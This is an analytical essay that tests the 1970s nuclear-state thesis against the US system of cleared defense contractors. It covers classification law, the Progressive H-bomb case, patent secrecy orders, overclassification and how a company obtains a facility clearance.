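# Cleared defense contractors and the nuclear-state thesis: can private firms work under bounded secrecy?

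## The nuclear-state thesis and why defense contractors are cited against it

Cleared defense contractors are private companies that the United States government allows to work with classified information. They design missiles, build submarines and write software for intelligence agencies, and they are ordinary firms with owners, competitors and employees who can quit. Within legal limits, officials classify information when they judge that its disclosure would harm national security. They label it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Since 1993 the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) has set the rules for companies that hold such material. A company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that the firm, as a legal entity, may have access to classified information.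 Each employee who handles the material also needs a personnel clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most of the program's more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

In the 1970s, critics of nuclear power argued that some technologies are so dangerous that a free society cannot guard them and stay free. The best-known form of this argument, the nuclear-state thesis, holds that guarding nuclear materials pushes a society toward surveillance and authoritarian control. Cleared defense contractors seem to be evidence against the thesis, because thousands of private firms now guard weapons secrets in a country that still holds elections and has independent courts. How strong that evidence is depends on the version of the thesis, since its proponents did not all claim the same thing. The answer also bears on newer technologies, including advanced AI, that private companies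 develop and a government may want guarded.

### Ayres and the plutonium economy

The most careful version of the thesis is *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), a long comment in a Harvard civil liberties journal. Ayres analyzed how a single proposal, for American utilities to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, would affect constitutional rights. The country later abandoned the plan.

The argument starts from the fact that reactors make plutonium as a by-product. In 1975, American practice was to leave it mixed with the other radioactive waste in the spent fuel, which is so dangerous to handle that a thief would need massive lead containers. Recycling would remove that protection. Plants would separate the plutonium and ship it to factories, which would blend it with uranium into new fuel and ship the fuel to reactor sites for storage. A thief could strike at any of these points. Separated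 plutonium needs no heavy shielding, so a few people could carry it off and work on it. The methods for building a crude bomb were already public, but private groups had no means of preparing weapons-grade fuel from ore. Ayres concluded that lack of plutonium was the one remaining obstacle to a privately built bomb. He put the yield of such a bomb at up to a kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT.

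Bookkeeping could not rule out theft. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the federal regulator, tolerated an error of 0.5 percent in a plant's plutonium accounts, and an employee could gradually take enough for a bomb within that margin, so employees had to be vetted. Congress had already amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1974 to let the AEC reserve certain jobs for people whose "character, associations, and loyalty" had passed an investigation. Ayres saw a hint of what such vetting might become at Kerr-McGee, a private company. It made workers at its nuclear fuel plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, take lie detector tests, with questions about union membership, talks with reporters, "anti-nuclear activities" and affairs with colleagues, and demoted those who refused. Ayres expected the courts to accept much of this, and even to let the government impose something like military discipline on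 civilian workers, because judges would not want to risk a mistake that could involve a nuclear bomb.

Ayres's argument also covers surveillance outside the plant. The Rosenbaum Report, a study for the AEC, called for safeguards that could stop an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders. It also called for advance warning, and described infiltration of suspect groups as the most important part of the intelligence work. Ayres found little in the law to restrain this. The Supreme Court had put almost no limits on informers. Wiretaps needed a warrant, but judges turned down none of the 816 applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972, though these figures show deference only if more of the applications deserved refusal. A federal district court had even excused the government for tapping the Jewish Defense League without a warrant, although nobody had shown that the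 group had ties to a foreign government. The court considered it enough that the group's activities might provoke reprisals against Americans in Moscow. Ayres thought most plots to steal plutonium would fit the same exception. An appeals court undercut that prediction when it reversed the ruling in June 1975, within months of the article.

If a theft succeeded despite all these measures, Ayres wrote, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming. Plutonium in a well-sealed container is hard to detect from a distance, so searchers would have to enter houses and cars. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant that names a particular place. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), however, the Supreme Court had let building inspectors obtain warrants for whole areas, reasoning that a court may balance the need to search against the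 intrusion. In the case of a missing bomb, that test seems to permit the search of an entire neighborhood. Ayres also discussed curfews, military detention and martial law. If the thieves allowed only a few hours, he expected brutal interrogations too, and he wrote that such measures would "approach the establishment of tyranny."

Finally, Ayres argued that courts would make exceptions to civil liberties under pressure, and that legislatures might find it impossible to strike a reasoned balance. As the stock of plutonium grew over the decades, so would the pressure to weaken both institutions and build up a central authority, which he called a "nuclear priesthood," a phrase already used in the debate. He proposed that government assess the harm to civil liberties before it licenses plutonium recycling, in the same kind of impact statement that it prepares for environmental harm, because afterward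 the case for each new intrusion "will seem compelling."

Ayres also conceded that private nuclear companies had operated under safeguards for two decades without serious threats to civil liberties, a point that later users of the thesis tend to omit. He saw the danger in recycling, which would put far more plutonium into commerce and bring far more people near it, from truck drivers to physicists.

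Forecasts of that second quantity soon fell. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear proliferation and safeguards* (1977), a study by Congress's technology advisers, revisited them in a chapter on *The Non-State Adversary*. Early projections had assumed some 2,000 reactors and a plutonium workforce of more than a million by 2020. The newer ones put 27,000 people in the fuel cycle in 2000, of whom at most 20,000 would need clearances. The lower numbers make the worry about mass vetting much weaker. They do less to weaken the worry about searches and martial law, because a single successful theft would be enough to lead to those.

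### Jungk and the bugging of Klaus Traube

The thesis got its name in West Germany in February 1977, when the journalist and futurologist Robert Jungk spoke at a rally against a planned reactor at Brokdorf, where police and protesters fought. He called what he feared the *Atomstaat*, or nuclear state. According to the Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, he came up with the phrase on the spot, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* popularized it. It became the title of a book the same year.

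Jungk (1977), in *The Nuclear State*, denied that there was any fundamental difference "between atoms for peace and atoms for war." Unlike Ayres's argument, his does not require a theft to happen first. Reactors and their waste need careful control for thousands of years, and Jungk thought that once a country has enough of them, the need for surveillance will mark its politics permanently. *The New Tyranny*, the American edition, states more bluntly that choosing nuclear energy will force people to give up their liberties to protect themselves from a catastrophe.

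Jungk based his case on reporting. Workers at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague told him about their exposure to radiation, and he wrote that they had sacrificed their freedom of speech along with their health. He also quoted a survey of the people German employers preferred not to hire, including smokers, women, foreigners and graduates of certain left-wing university departments. He predicted that the nuclear industry would go further and look for "even an unorthodox life-style." The survey is awkward evidence for his argument because it covered German companies in general, and so shows that employers pried into private lives even at companies that had no plutonium to protect. His largest prediction, as quoted by the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, was that terrorism and "atomic anxiety" would lead industrial states to join their separate data banks into one system for watching citizens.

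A few days after the Brokdorf speech, a real case came to light. Klaus Traube ran the program to develop fast breeders, reactors that run on plutonium, at the West German manufacturer Interatom. According to Time, the Verfassungsschutz, the domestic intelligence service, was tapping the telephone of Inge Hornischer, a lawyer whose clients included the terrorist Wilfried Böse. Agents noticed frequent calls from a man named Klaus and identified him as Traube. They learned that he had spent ten days on holiday in Yugoslavia with Hans-Joachim Klein, who four months later took part in the attack on the OPEC oil ministers in Vienna. The service warned Interatom. Soon after the Vienna attack, while Traube was skiing in St. Moritz, agents broke into his house near Cologne, photographed his papers and planted a microphone. It recorded nothing incriminating, and two months later they broke in again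 to remove it.

Interatom fired Traube in February 1976. He demanded an investigation and received a letter clearing him of wrongdoing, but did not get his job back. The public heard nothing until *Der Spiegel* obtained the file a year later. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, defended the break-in under a constitutional clause on "imminent danger" and cited three attempts by terrorists to enter French nuclear facilities in 1975. Jungk told reporters that the country was "already on our way to a nuclear state." Maihofer resigned in June 1978, and the operation is now generally regarded as illegal.

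Much of the affair is close to what Ayres had predicted for plutonium workers. Fear of terrorism started the surveillance, since the service was tapping Hornischer's telephone because of her clients before it had any idea that a reactor engineer was on the line. Because of Traube's knowledge, the service went from tapping calls to placing a microphone in a private house. His employer then punished him for his acquaintances, on the state's information, and continued to do so after the state had cleared him. But the press exposed the operation and a minister lost his post over it, and Jungk's nuclear state would not be expected to correct itself in that way.

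### Winner's two distinctions

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986), an essay first published in 1980, offers a way to separate claims of this sort, which are easy to confuse. In it, the political theorist Langdon Winner asks whether technical things can have political properties. Some plainly do because of a design that could have been different. The essay's famous example is a set of parkway bridges on Long Island, built so low that buses, and the poorer people who rode them, could not pass. Nuclear technology raises the harder possibility that a society that adopts a certain technology also takes on a particular form of political life, whatever the design.

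Winner first asks how strong any such claim is. A writer may hold that a technology *requires* certain social conditions, as a practical rather than logical necessity, much as a car requires wheels. Or the writer may say only that the technology is strongly *compatible* with those conditions, so that it fits them well but could work without them. Winner also asks where the conditions apply. They can be *internal* to the organization that runs the technology or *external* to it, in the surrounding society. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that the machinery of a cotton mill forces discipline on everyone who works there. This is an internal claim, and Engels treated its implications for the rest of society as a separate matter.

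Put together, the distinctions give four kinds of claim. Winner drew no grid, but the essay has an example for every cell.

| | Internal (inside the organization) | External (in the wider society) |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | The atom bomb needs a rigid, centralized chain of command. | Wider use of nuclear power "must lead society toward authoritarianism," in the words of the environmentalist Denis Hayes. |
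| **Compatibility** | Railways, refineries and other large systems suit centralized, hierarchical management. | Solar power suits a democratic and egalitarian society. |

Railways arguably belong one row higher in the table, since the business historian Alfred Chandler held that they required a hierarchy of managers. Winner thought the evidence showed that hierarchy and the technology fit closely together. He left open whether hierarchy was required, because other writers could point to self-managed factories in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Sweden.

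Winner had no such doubts about the bomb. He wrote that its internal social system "must be authoritarian; there is no other way," under any kind of government. But in the next sentence he wrote that democratic states must try to keep the structures and mentality of nuclear weapons management from "spilling over" into the polity as a whole. This concession treats containment as something a democracy can attempt, so strict control inside the organization does not by itself settle what happens outside. Winner did not say the attempt would succeed. He distrusted the comfortable American belief that authority inside a company has no effect on public life, and cited a study of business leaders who saw the firm as a model for government, though he called such findings "far from conclusive."

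Winner quoted Ayres on plutonium and added an account of how the pressure works. He allowed that nothing about a technology is required in an absolute sense. But once the plants are running, he argued, reasons for adapting society to them spring up "as spontaneously as flowers in the spring," and people who object on grounds of liberty start to look like dreamers. The pressure works by changing what counts as a good argument. This puts Ayres somewhere between the two rows of the grid, because his claim is about pressures that courts could in principle resist but usually will not. Jungk belongs in the top right corner with Hayes.

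### The argument from cleared contractors

Opponents of the thesis were already answering it by 1977, when the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed the American debate. Some people shared Ayres's fears and wanted Congress to reject recycling. Others replied that operators of military and commercial nuclear plants had run safeguards successfully for decades. They saw a plutonium industry as an expansion of existing practice, in which anyone who chose to work would accept a clearance as part of the job. A third, more cautious group would go ahead only if Americans accepted some permanent risk of theft and gave up the most intrusive vetting and surveillance, even where these might make theft slightly less likely. The office thought each camp was partly right, but remarked that the two willing to go ahead relied on "highly optimistic assumptions" about how stable the country would remain.

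Citing defense contractors extends the reply about nuclear operators to a much larger industry. The argument below is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author:

1. According to the nuclear-state thesis, guarding a technology that could cause a catastrophe spreads surveillance and control through the rest of society.
2. Cleared contractors guard technology of that kind.
3. The control that comes with the work has stayed inside the firms.

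If all of this is true, the thesis is false, at least as a general law. The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises.

One lasting counterexample is enough to refute Hayes and Jungk, because they made a claim about what must happen. Ayres's thesis is harder to refute. He expected the pressure to grow with the amount of plutonium that someone could steal, and to become irresistible after a theft, so a calm record under other conditions is compatible with his thesis. He himself said that the private nuclear industry's record had been calm so far. A critic can fairly answer that if the thesis applies only to a fuel cycle that the United States never adopted, it has little bearing on anything else.

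Some cleared contractors handle nuclear weapons and materials, and those firms are the closest test of the thesis. But much of what the NISP protects is information, and plenty of cleared work has nothing to do with catastrophe. If a spy copies a missile design, searching a city won't undo the leak, so the government has little reason to respond with the house-to-house searches and martial law that Ayres feared most. The absence of such measures from the history of the defense industry is therefore weak evidence about what would follow a plutonium theft.

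The claim that control has stayed inside the firms is the most open to argument, because the boundary is unclear. *The Non-State Adversary* describes a full background investigation as reaching outside the firm, with the investigator asking neighbors, former employers and associates about an applicant's loyalty, character and way of life. More important, the state carries out most of the surveillance that the thesis warns of. The Rosenbaum Report stated explicitly that infiltrating suspect groups was a job for agencies such as the FBI and the CIA, not the AEC. In Traube's case, an intelligence service planted the microphone, and the company received a warning and acted on it. The civil liberties lawyer John Shattuck, writing after a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on the secrecy agreements that CIA officers sign, counted nuclear power as part of a "national security state" whose reach he also saw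 in the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. If Shattuck is right, any spread of control would show up in the intelligence agencies' files, and someone who examined only the contractors could conclude that control was well contained even if it was not.

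## What it means for secrecy to be bounded

Every state keeps military secrets, and a dictatorship can hire private firms to work on them. Cleared contractors therefore count against the nuclear-state thesis only if their secrecy has limits. Bounded secrecy is secrecy that passes six tests, or at least most of them:

1. Is the subject matter limited, so that officials cannot make whatever they like secret?
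2. Did the people who must keep the secret consent to keep it?
3. Can the government identify the people who are bound?
4. Do the restrictions apply only in certain places?
5. Does the secrecy expire?
6. Can someone outside the agency that imposed the secrecy review it?

This working definition has no legal standing, and most of its tests are matters of degree. Consent is the most important test for the thesis, because Ayres and Jungk feared most for people who had never chosen nuclear work, such as families in a searched neighborhood or citizens in a police data bank. The tests cover only duties of silence, not surveillance by intelligence services.

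American law makes information secret in several ways. Ordinary classification covers most of what contractors hold, while the rules for nuclear weapons data and patent applications also apply to people with no connection to the government.

### Classification by executive order

The president sets most of the rules for ordinary classification. The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supervises the system. The White House began an effort to overhaul the rules in 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In August 2026, ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still treated the 2009 order as the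 governing text.

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to make original classification decisions, and 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of that authority in fiscal 2024. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone else must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or programs for safeguarding nuclear materials. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

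The ownership condition is the main limit on classifying private information. If a company invents something with its own money and no classified material, and the government has no control over the result, the order gives officials no power to classify it. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether officials could classify the model weights of a privately trained AI system. Contractors cannot make original classification decisions. If they produce something for the government that they think needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

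The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Nor may they classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security." These limits are weaker than they look. The ban on hiding lawbreaking depends on the official's purpose. An official may classify the record of an illegal program to protect a source, and outsiders can rarely prove a different motive. The research clause does not protect basic science with an obvious military use. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the standard.

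Classification is designed to expire. When officials classify something, they must set a date or event for its declassification. If they cannot set an earlier date, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency claims one of nine exemptions. Exempted records are generally declassified at 50 years. Some stay classified until 75, including those that would identify human sources or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An appeals panel can approve even longer terms.

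The people bound by secrecy are easy to identify, because access requires a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. The order also limits where classified material can go. Holders may not remove it from official premises without authorization, and officials who share it outside the executive branch must ensure it has equivalent protection there.

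The order is weakest on outside review. Employees with access may challenge a classification, and the agency must protect them from retribution. Members of the public may request a declassification review. Both groups can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The panel is independent of the agency that classified the document, but all its members are executive branch officials, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the president.

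Congress and the courts also have some power over what stays secret. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists procedures that give Congress the final say on declassifying intelligence. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies can withhold classified records only if they "are in fact properly classified," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, and a judge can decide whether they are. But information requests, public requests for review and internal challenges cannot release properly classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* (2016). An agency head may still release it when the public interest outweighs the damage, but outsiders have no formal way to ask for that decision.

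### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The order leaves nuclear weapons information to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. No official has to decide that a particular fact is dangerous. Goodale (1979), in his *New York Law Journal* column *‘Born Classified’*, wrote that the government therefore need not show that anyone ever classified the information, or that it leaked from a government file. The act also forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. Someone who works out a bomb design in a public library could break this law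 by publishing it.

The government tested that reading in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." The government asked a federal court to block publication. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order barring it on March 9 and replaced that order with a preliminary injunction later that month.

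In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in its article, that other countries already had it or could get it, and that a court should not censor the press in peacetime on conjecture. It also argued that citizens needed the article for an informed debate about nuclear weapons. The government conceded that some of the material was public but argued that a core of it was not, and that separately harmless facts can become dangerous when an author combines them. Its witnesses included the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons, which the public literature did not.

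Warren accepted Bethe's account. The judge thought that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industrial base. The defendants relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that those papers were historical, that the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute had covered them. He decided the case on a "disparity of risk." A mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," while a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom but do damage that a later court or legislature could repair.

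This is very close to Ayres's prediction four years earlier that judges would not risk a mistake that could involve a nuclear bomb. Warren's reasoning is also hard to limit. His opinion includes no estimate of how likely the article was to lead to a war, and if the imagined disaster is large enough, the comparison favors suppression at almost any probability. The reasoning also isn't specific to nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle out of court, warned Warren that similar cases could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

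The injunction did not keep the information secret. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) describes a motion for reconsideration in which the defendants argued that the three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already in the public domain. The ban stayed in place and, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, lasted six months and nineteen days in all. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that other newspapers published the information, the government then abandoned the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. Warren had expected the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, but it never did, so the only judicial support for this use of the act is one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

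The case therefore partly supports each side. A court silenced people who had made no promises to the government, for exactly the reason given in the nuclear-state thesis. But the government had to argue for the ban before a judge, and the secret still became public within the year.

Since then the Energy Department has adopted rules that make the "born secret" idea less automatic. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether information that private persons generate without a government contract is Restricted Data, and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision to the public, though the notice need not give any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90* (2025). So a senior official has to act before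 the department treats a private person's work as secret, but the person's consent is still not needed.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Inventors can face similar restrictions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes disclosure would be "detrimental to national security." The Patent Office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016).

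A Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. One is meant to prevent unlawful exports. Another applies to applications that contain classified technical data, which the inventor must treat like any other classified material. The third, the general secrecy order, covers cases that fit neither.

The number of secrecy orders in force has been growing because the government rescinds far fewer than it imposes. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, it imposed 674 and rescinded 81. Patent Office figures collected by Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders in that fiscal year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks*, a less authoritative source, gave a figure of 6,543 for 2025.

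Most of these orders bind people who already work with the government, since most of the inventions involved had government support. Orders on private inventors, which the Patent Office calls "John Doe" orders, made up only 76 of the 674, and there were none in fiscal 2024. The speaker in the video counted 18 for fiscal 2025. But as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the power to issue secrecy orders extends to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, which it cannot classify by executive order.

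Patent secrecy also does poorly on most of the other tests. When the Federation of American Scientists looked at the figures for 2018, the government had not released its criteria for imposing orders, so outsiders could not tell how much subject matter the orders could cover. An order lasts one year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor can petition the Commissioner for Patents to lift it and then appeal, but the speaker in *Your patent sucks* said that both steps stay within the agency.

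### Who has agreed to keep the secret

The table applies the six tests to each system. The Restricted Data column describes an outsider's position, such as Morland's, because employees of nuclear weapons contractors agree to keep such data secret just as other cleared employees do.

| Test | Classification at a cleared contractor | Restricted Data, for outsiders | Patent secrecy orders |
|---|---|---|---|
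| Subject | Eight categories, and only information the government owns, controls or had produced | Nuclear weapons and materials, but "all data" about them | Any invention whose disclosure officials consider harmful |
| Consent | Yes | No | No |
| Persons | Cleared individuals with a need to know | Anyone | The inventor |
| Place | Approved premises | No limit | No limit |
| Time | Usually 25 years at most, with exemptions | No date | One year, renewable without limit |
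| Outside review | An interagency panel; limited review by courts and Congress | A court, if the government sues | Petition and appeal within the agency |

The contractors differ from Morland and the private inventors because they consented to secrecy. A cleared company chose to seek classified work and signed a security agreement with the government. Each employee with access has also signed a nondisclosure agreement. Those who refuse to sign lose the assignment, and perhaps the job, but can work elsewhere. Morland signed no such agreement. A private inventor could avoid a secrecy order by never applying for a patent, but an application is a request to publish under legal protection, so it is hard to read as a promise to keep the invention secret.

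The consent of contractor employees has its own weaknesses. They give it before they know what they will learn, and they cannot withdraw it, because the duty of silence continues after they leave the job. How freely they consent also depends on their alternatives. An aerospace engineer who dislikes clearances can design airliners, but if the government required a clearance for all aircraft work, the engineer's consent would be much less free.

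### Overclassification and the official reply

The main objection to calling the contractor system bounded is that officials do not respect the bounds. Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the order's standard, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. It also expands what employees have agreed to keep secret, since those who sign a nondisclosure agreement promise to protect whatever officials choose to mark as classified.

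Officials largely concede the point. In the 2024 report, ISOO's director told the president that the system had "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification." The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) names overclassification as a focus of the board, which Congress created to advise on such matters. The board's most striking example is a set of records that the 9/11 Commission wanted made public, including 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of what presidents had read about al-Qaeda before the attacks. The records were still secret more than two decades later.

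Nobody knows how common overclassification is. The last government-wide counts of classification decisions are from 2017, as Lauren Harper noted in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). That year, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions, and people who reused classified information in new documents and carried its markings forward made 49 million derivative ones. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

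The inspection results are poor, but most of the problems have little to do with overclassification. ISOO's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34 percent. The most common was a missing list of sources, which is weak evidence about whether the document should have been secret. They also reviewed nine classification guides, the manuals staff use to decide what to classify, and found faults in eight. Three guides gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much to the user's judgment, and these faults bear more directly on overclassification.

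Appeals give better evidence. In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel ruled on 33 documents that agencies had refused to release. It declassified 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agencies on seven. The agencies did poorly, but the documents were not a random sample, because people appeal when they think they can win. Many were also old, including a set about Laos in 1961, and secrecy that made sense at the time may have lasted too long. Even if so, the expiry dates were not working as they should.

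Delay also undermines the right to review. The appeal over the Laos papers dated from 2014 and took about ten years to decide. Around 1,200 appeals were pending at the end of fiscal 2024. The panel had decided 14 that year and closed 44 for administrative reasons. At that pace, it would need about twenty years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals. More than half of the pending cases are before the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

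ISOO replies that better management can fix much of this. In an August notice, ISOO (2026) allows the panel to send overdue cases back to the agencies for expedited decisions. It also tells agencies to treat the panel's rulings as precedents and revise their classification guides to match, so that one ruling can settle many cases. The precedent rule could make a real difference. Sending cases back is less promising, because an agency that has already missed its one-year deadline gets another year.

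Other officials are relying on technology. The State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for release by June 2024. In November 2026 the Defense Department introduced a new system for handling classified information because of its "growing volume of classified material," according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Faster review will help with old secrets but won't stop officials from creating new ones. The Pentagon has also asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information," which would bypass the order's limits, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026).

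Harper argues that the executive branch cannot be left to police itself. She wants Congress to write the standards into law and make each agency spend a tenth as much on declassification as it does on classification. She also proposes cash awards for employees who successfully challenge a classification in good faith. Contractor staff would be natural candidates, since they work with classified material every day and the order says that people with access are "encouraged and expected" to object to improper markings. Some objections may be settled inside the agencies, but very few go further. In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel received only one challenge from someone with authorized access. The challenger was an employee or other holder at the National Security Agency, and the panel upheld the agency's decision.

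## How a company gets, keeps and loses a facility clearance

The rules for getting a facility clearance used to vary by agency. By 1990 an estimated 21 agencies had their own security requirements for contractors, and even the type of safe a company needed for the same item could differ between agencies, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that introduced the present rules. These differences raised the price of what the government bought. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered a study of a single security program, and he created the program in January 1993.

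*Executive Order 12829* (1993), reproduced by the National Archives, put the Secretary of Defense in charge of inspecting contractors and deciding which were eligible for access to classified information. But the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the head of intelligence kept control over access to their own secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now does this work for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. It covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

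For most of the program's life, its operating manual was a Defense Department document that companies promised to follow when they signed a security agreement. In February 2021 the manual became a federal regulation, and companies had six months to comply. The regulation also added duties, such as requiring contractors' cleared employees to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. The department set the deadline for public comments five days before the regulation took effect.

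### Finding a sponsor

Suppose a software company called Tidewell, with 80 employees, sells airlines a program that predicts when engine parts will fail. A shipbuilder with a Navy contract wants to adapt the program for submarine pumps, and the pump data are classified Secret.

Tidewell cannot apply for a clearance itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires a sponsor, which can be a government contracting office or a company that is already cleared. The shipbuilder qualifies, so it sends DCSA a request explaining why Tidewell must see classified information to meet a legitimate government need. A sponsor can do this as early as the bidding stage, but agencies try to plan contracts so that only the winning bidder has to go through the process.

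Other rules tie clearances to actual work. Tidewell may not advertise its facility clearance, although it may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. It also may not build up a reserve of cleared employees by requesting more clearances than its contracts require. These limits keep the program from spreading to companies that have no classified work to do. They also make it hard for newcomers to enter, because they must persuade a customer to sponsor them before they have any record of handling secrets.

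DCSA then decides whether Tidewell is eligible. The company must be organized under American or tribal law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest and lawful business. It must have enough cleared staff to run a security program. Foreign owners or partners must not have so much influence that a clearance would be against the national interest. The company must also not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests," in the agency's judgment. This last condition is open-ended, so DCSA can refuse a company that meets all the others.

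Much of the review concerns who owns the company. DCSA's *Mitigation Process* lists the papers a private corporation like Tidewell has to submit, including its certificate of incorporation, bylaws, latest board minutes, an organization chart, and a list of shareholders with their percentages. A public company submits securities filings that identify anyone who holds five percent or more. Every applicant also fills out Standard Form 328, which asks about foreign interests. If a company can't provide everything, DCSA stops processing the application.

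The form is a burden even for companies with no foreign owner. One question covers agreements with foreign persons. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an industry representative's complaint in March 2026 that companies spend months on internal coordination to answer it, often over irrelevant commercial deals. Tidewell, for example, might have to go through its contracts with every foreign airline.

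Tidewell also signs a security agreement with DCSA, promising to follow the manual and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

### Clearing or excluding the people in charge

Three officials at Tidewell need personnel clearances at the same level as the company's. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the site. The facility security officer directs the protection of classified material, and the insider-threat official runs a program to detect employees who might misuse their access. All three must be U.S. citizens, except in unusual cases. One person can hold more than one of these positions, which allows some cleared companies to consist of a single person.

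The senior official can't delegate accountability for the site to a subordinate, so Tidewell's chief executive has to go through a background investigation herself. If she refuses or fails, the company must put someone else in charge of the cleared business or do without a clearance.

DCSA decides which other owners, directors and executives need clearances. The board can formally exclude the rest by passing a resolution that the person will not have access to classified information and does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's classified work. This is easy to establish for Tidewell's head of airline sales, but harder for a majority shareholder who chooses the board, because the shareholder could affect how the company performs a contract without seeing any classified information.

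If Tidewell hires a new chief executive, the rules let the board temporarily exclude him while he is investigated for a clearance, as long as a cleared employee takes over his security duties. The board can't do this for the security officer or the insider-threat official, because a company must have a cleared person in each position to meet the conditions for keeping its clearance.

### Storage and computers

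A facility clearance makes Tidewell eligible to receive Secret information but does not allow it to keep any on its premises. DCSA must separately approve how the company would protect information stored there. Many companies never seek this approval. DCSA officials told GAO that about 8,000 cleared facilities access classified material only at other sites, such as military bases or another contractor's offices. Tidewell's engineers could do this too, by working at the shipyard.

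If Tidewell needs to keep the pump data at its own site, it has to buy a government-approved safe or build a secure area. Material that is too large for a safe, or used too often to keep in one, can go in a "closed area," a room that meets the government's standards for protecting it outside working hours. Since January 2026, companies have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures. This saves time, but the company now certifies a safeguard that an inspector used to check first.

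Getting secure space can still take a long time. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative said that accrediting a facility took 12 to 18 months. Someone from another company told the committee that their company had spent more than a year trying to get the account code it needed to order a safe.

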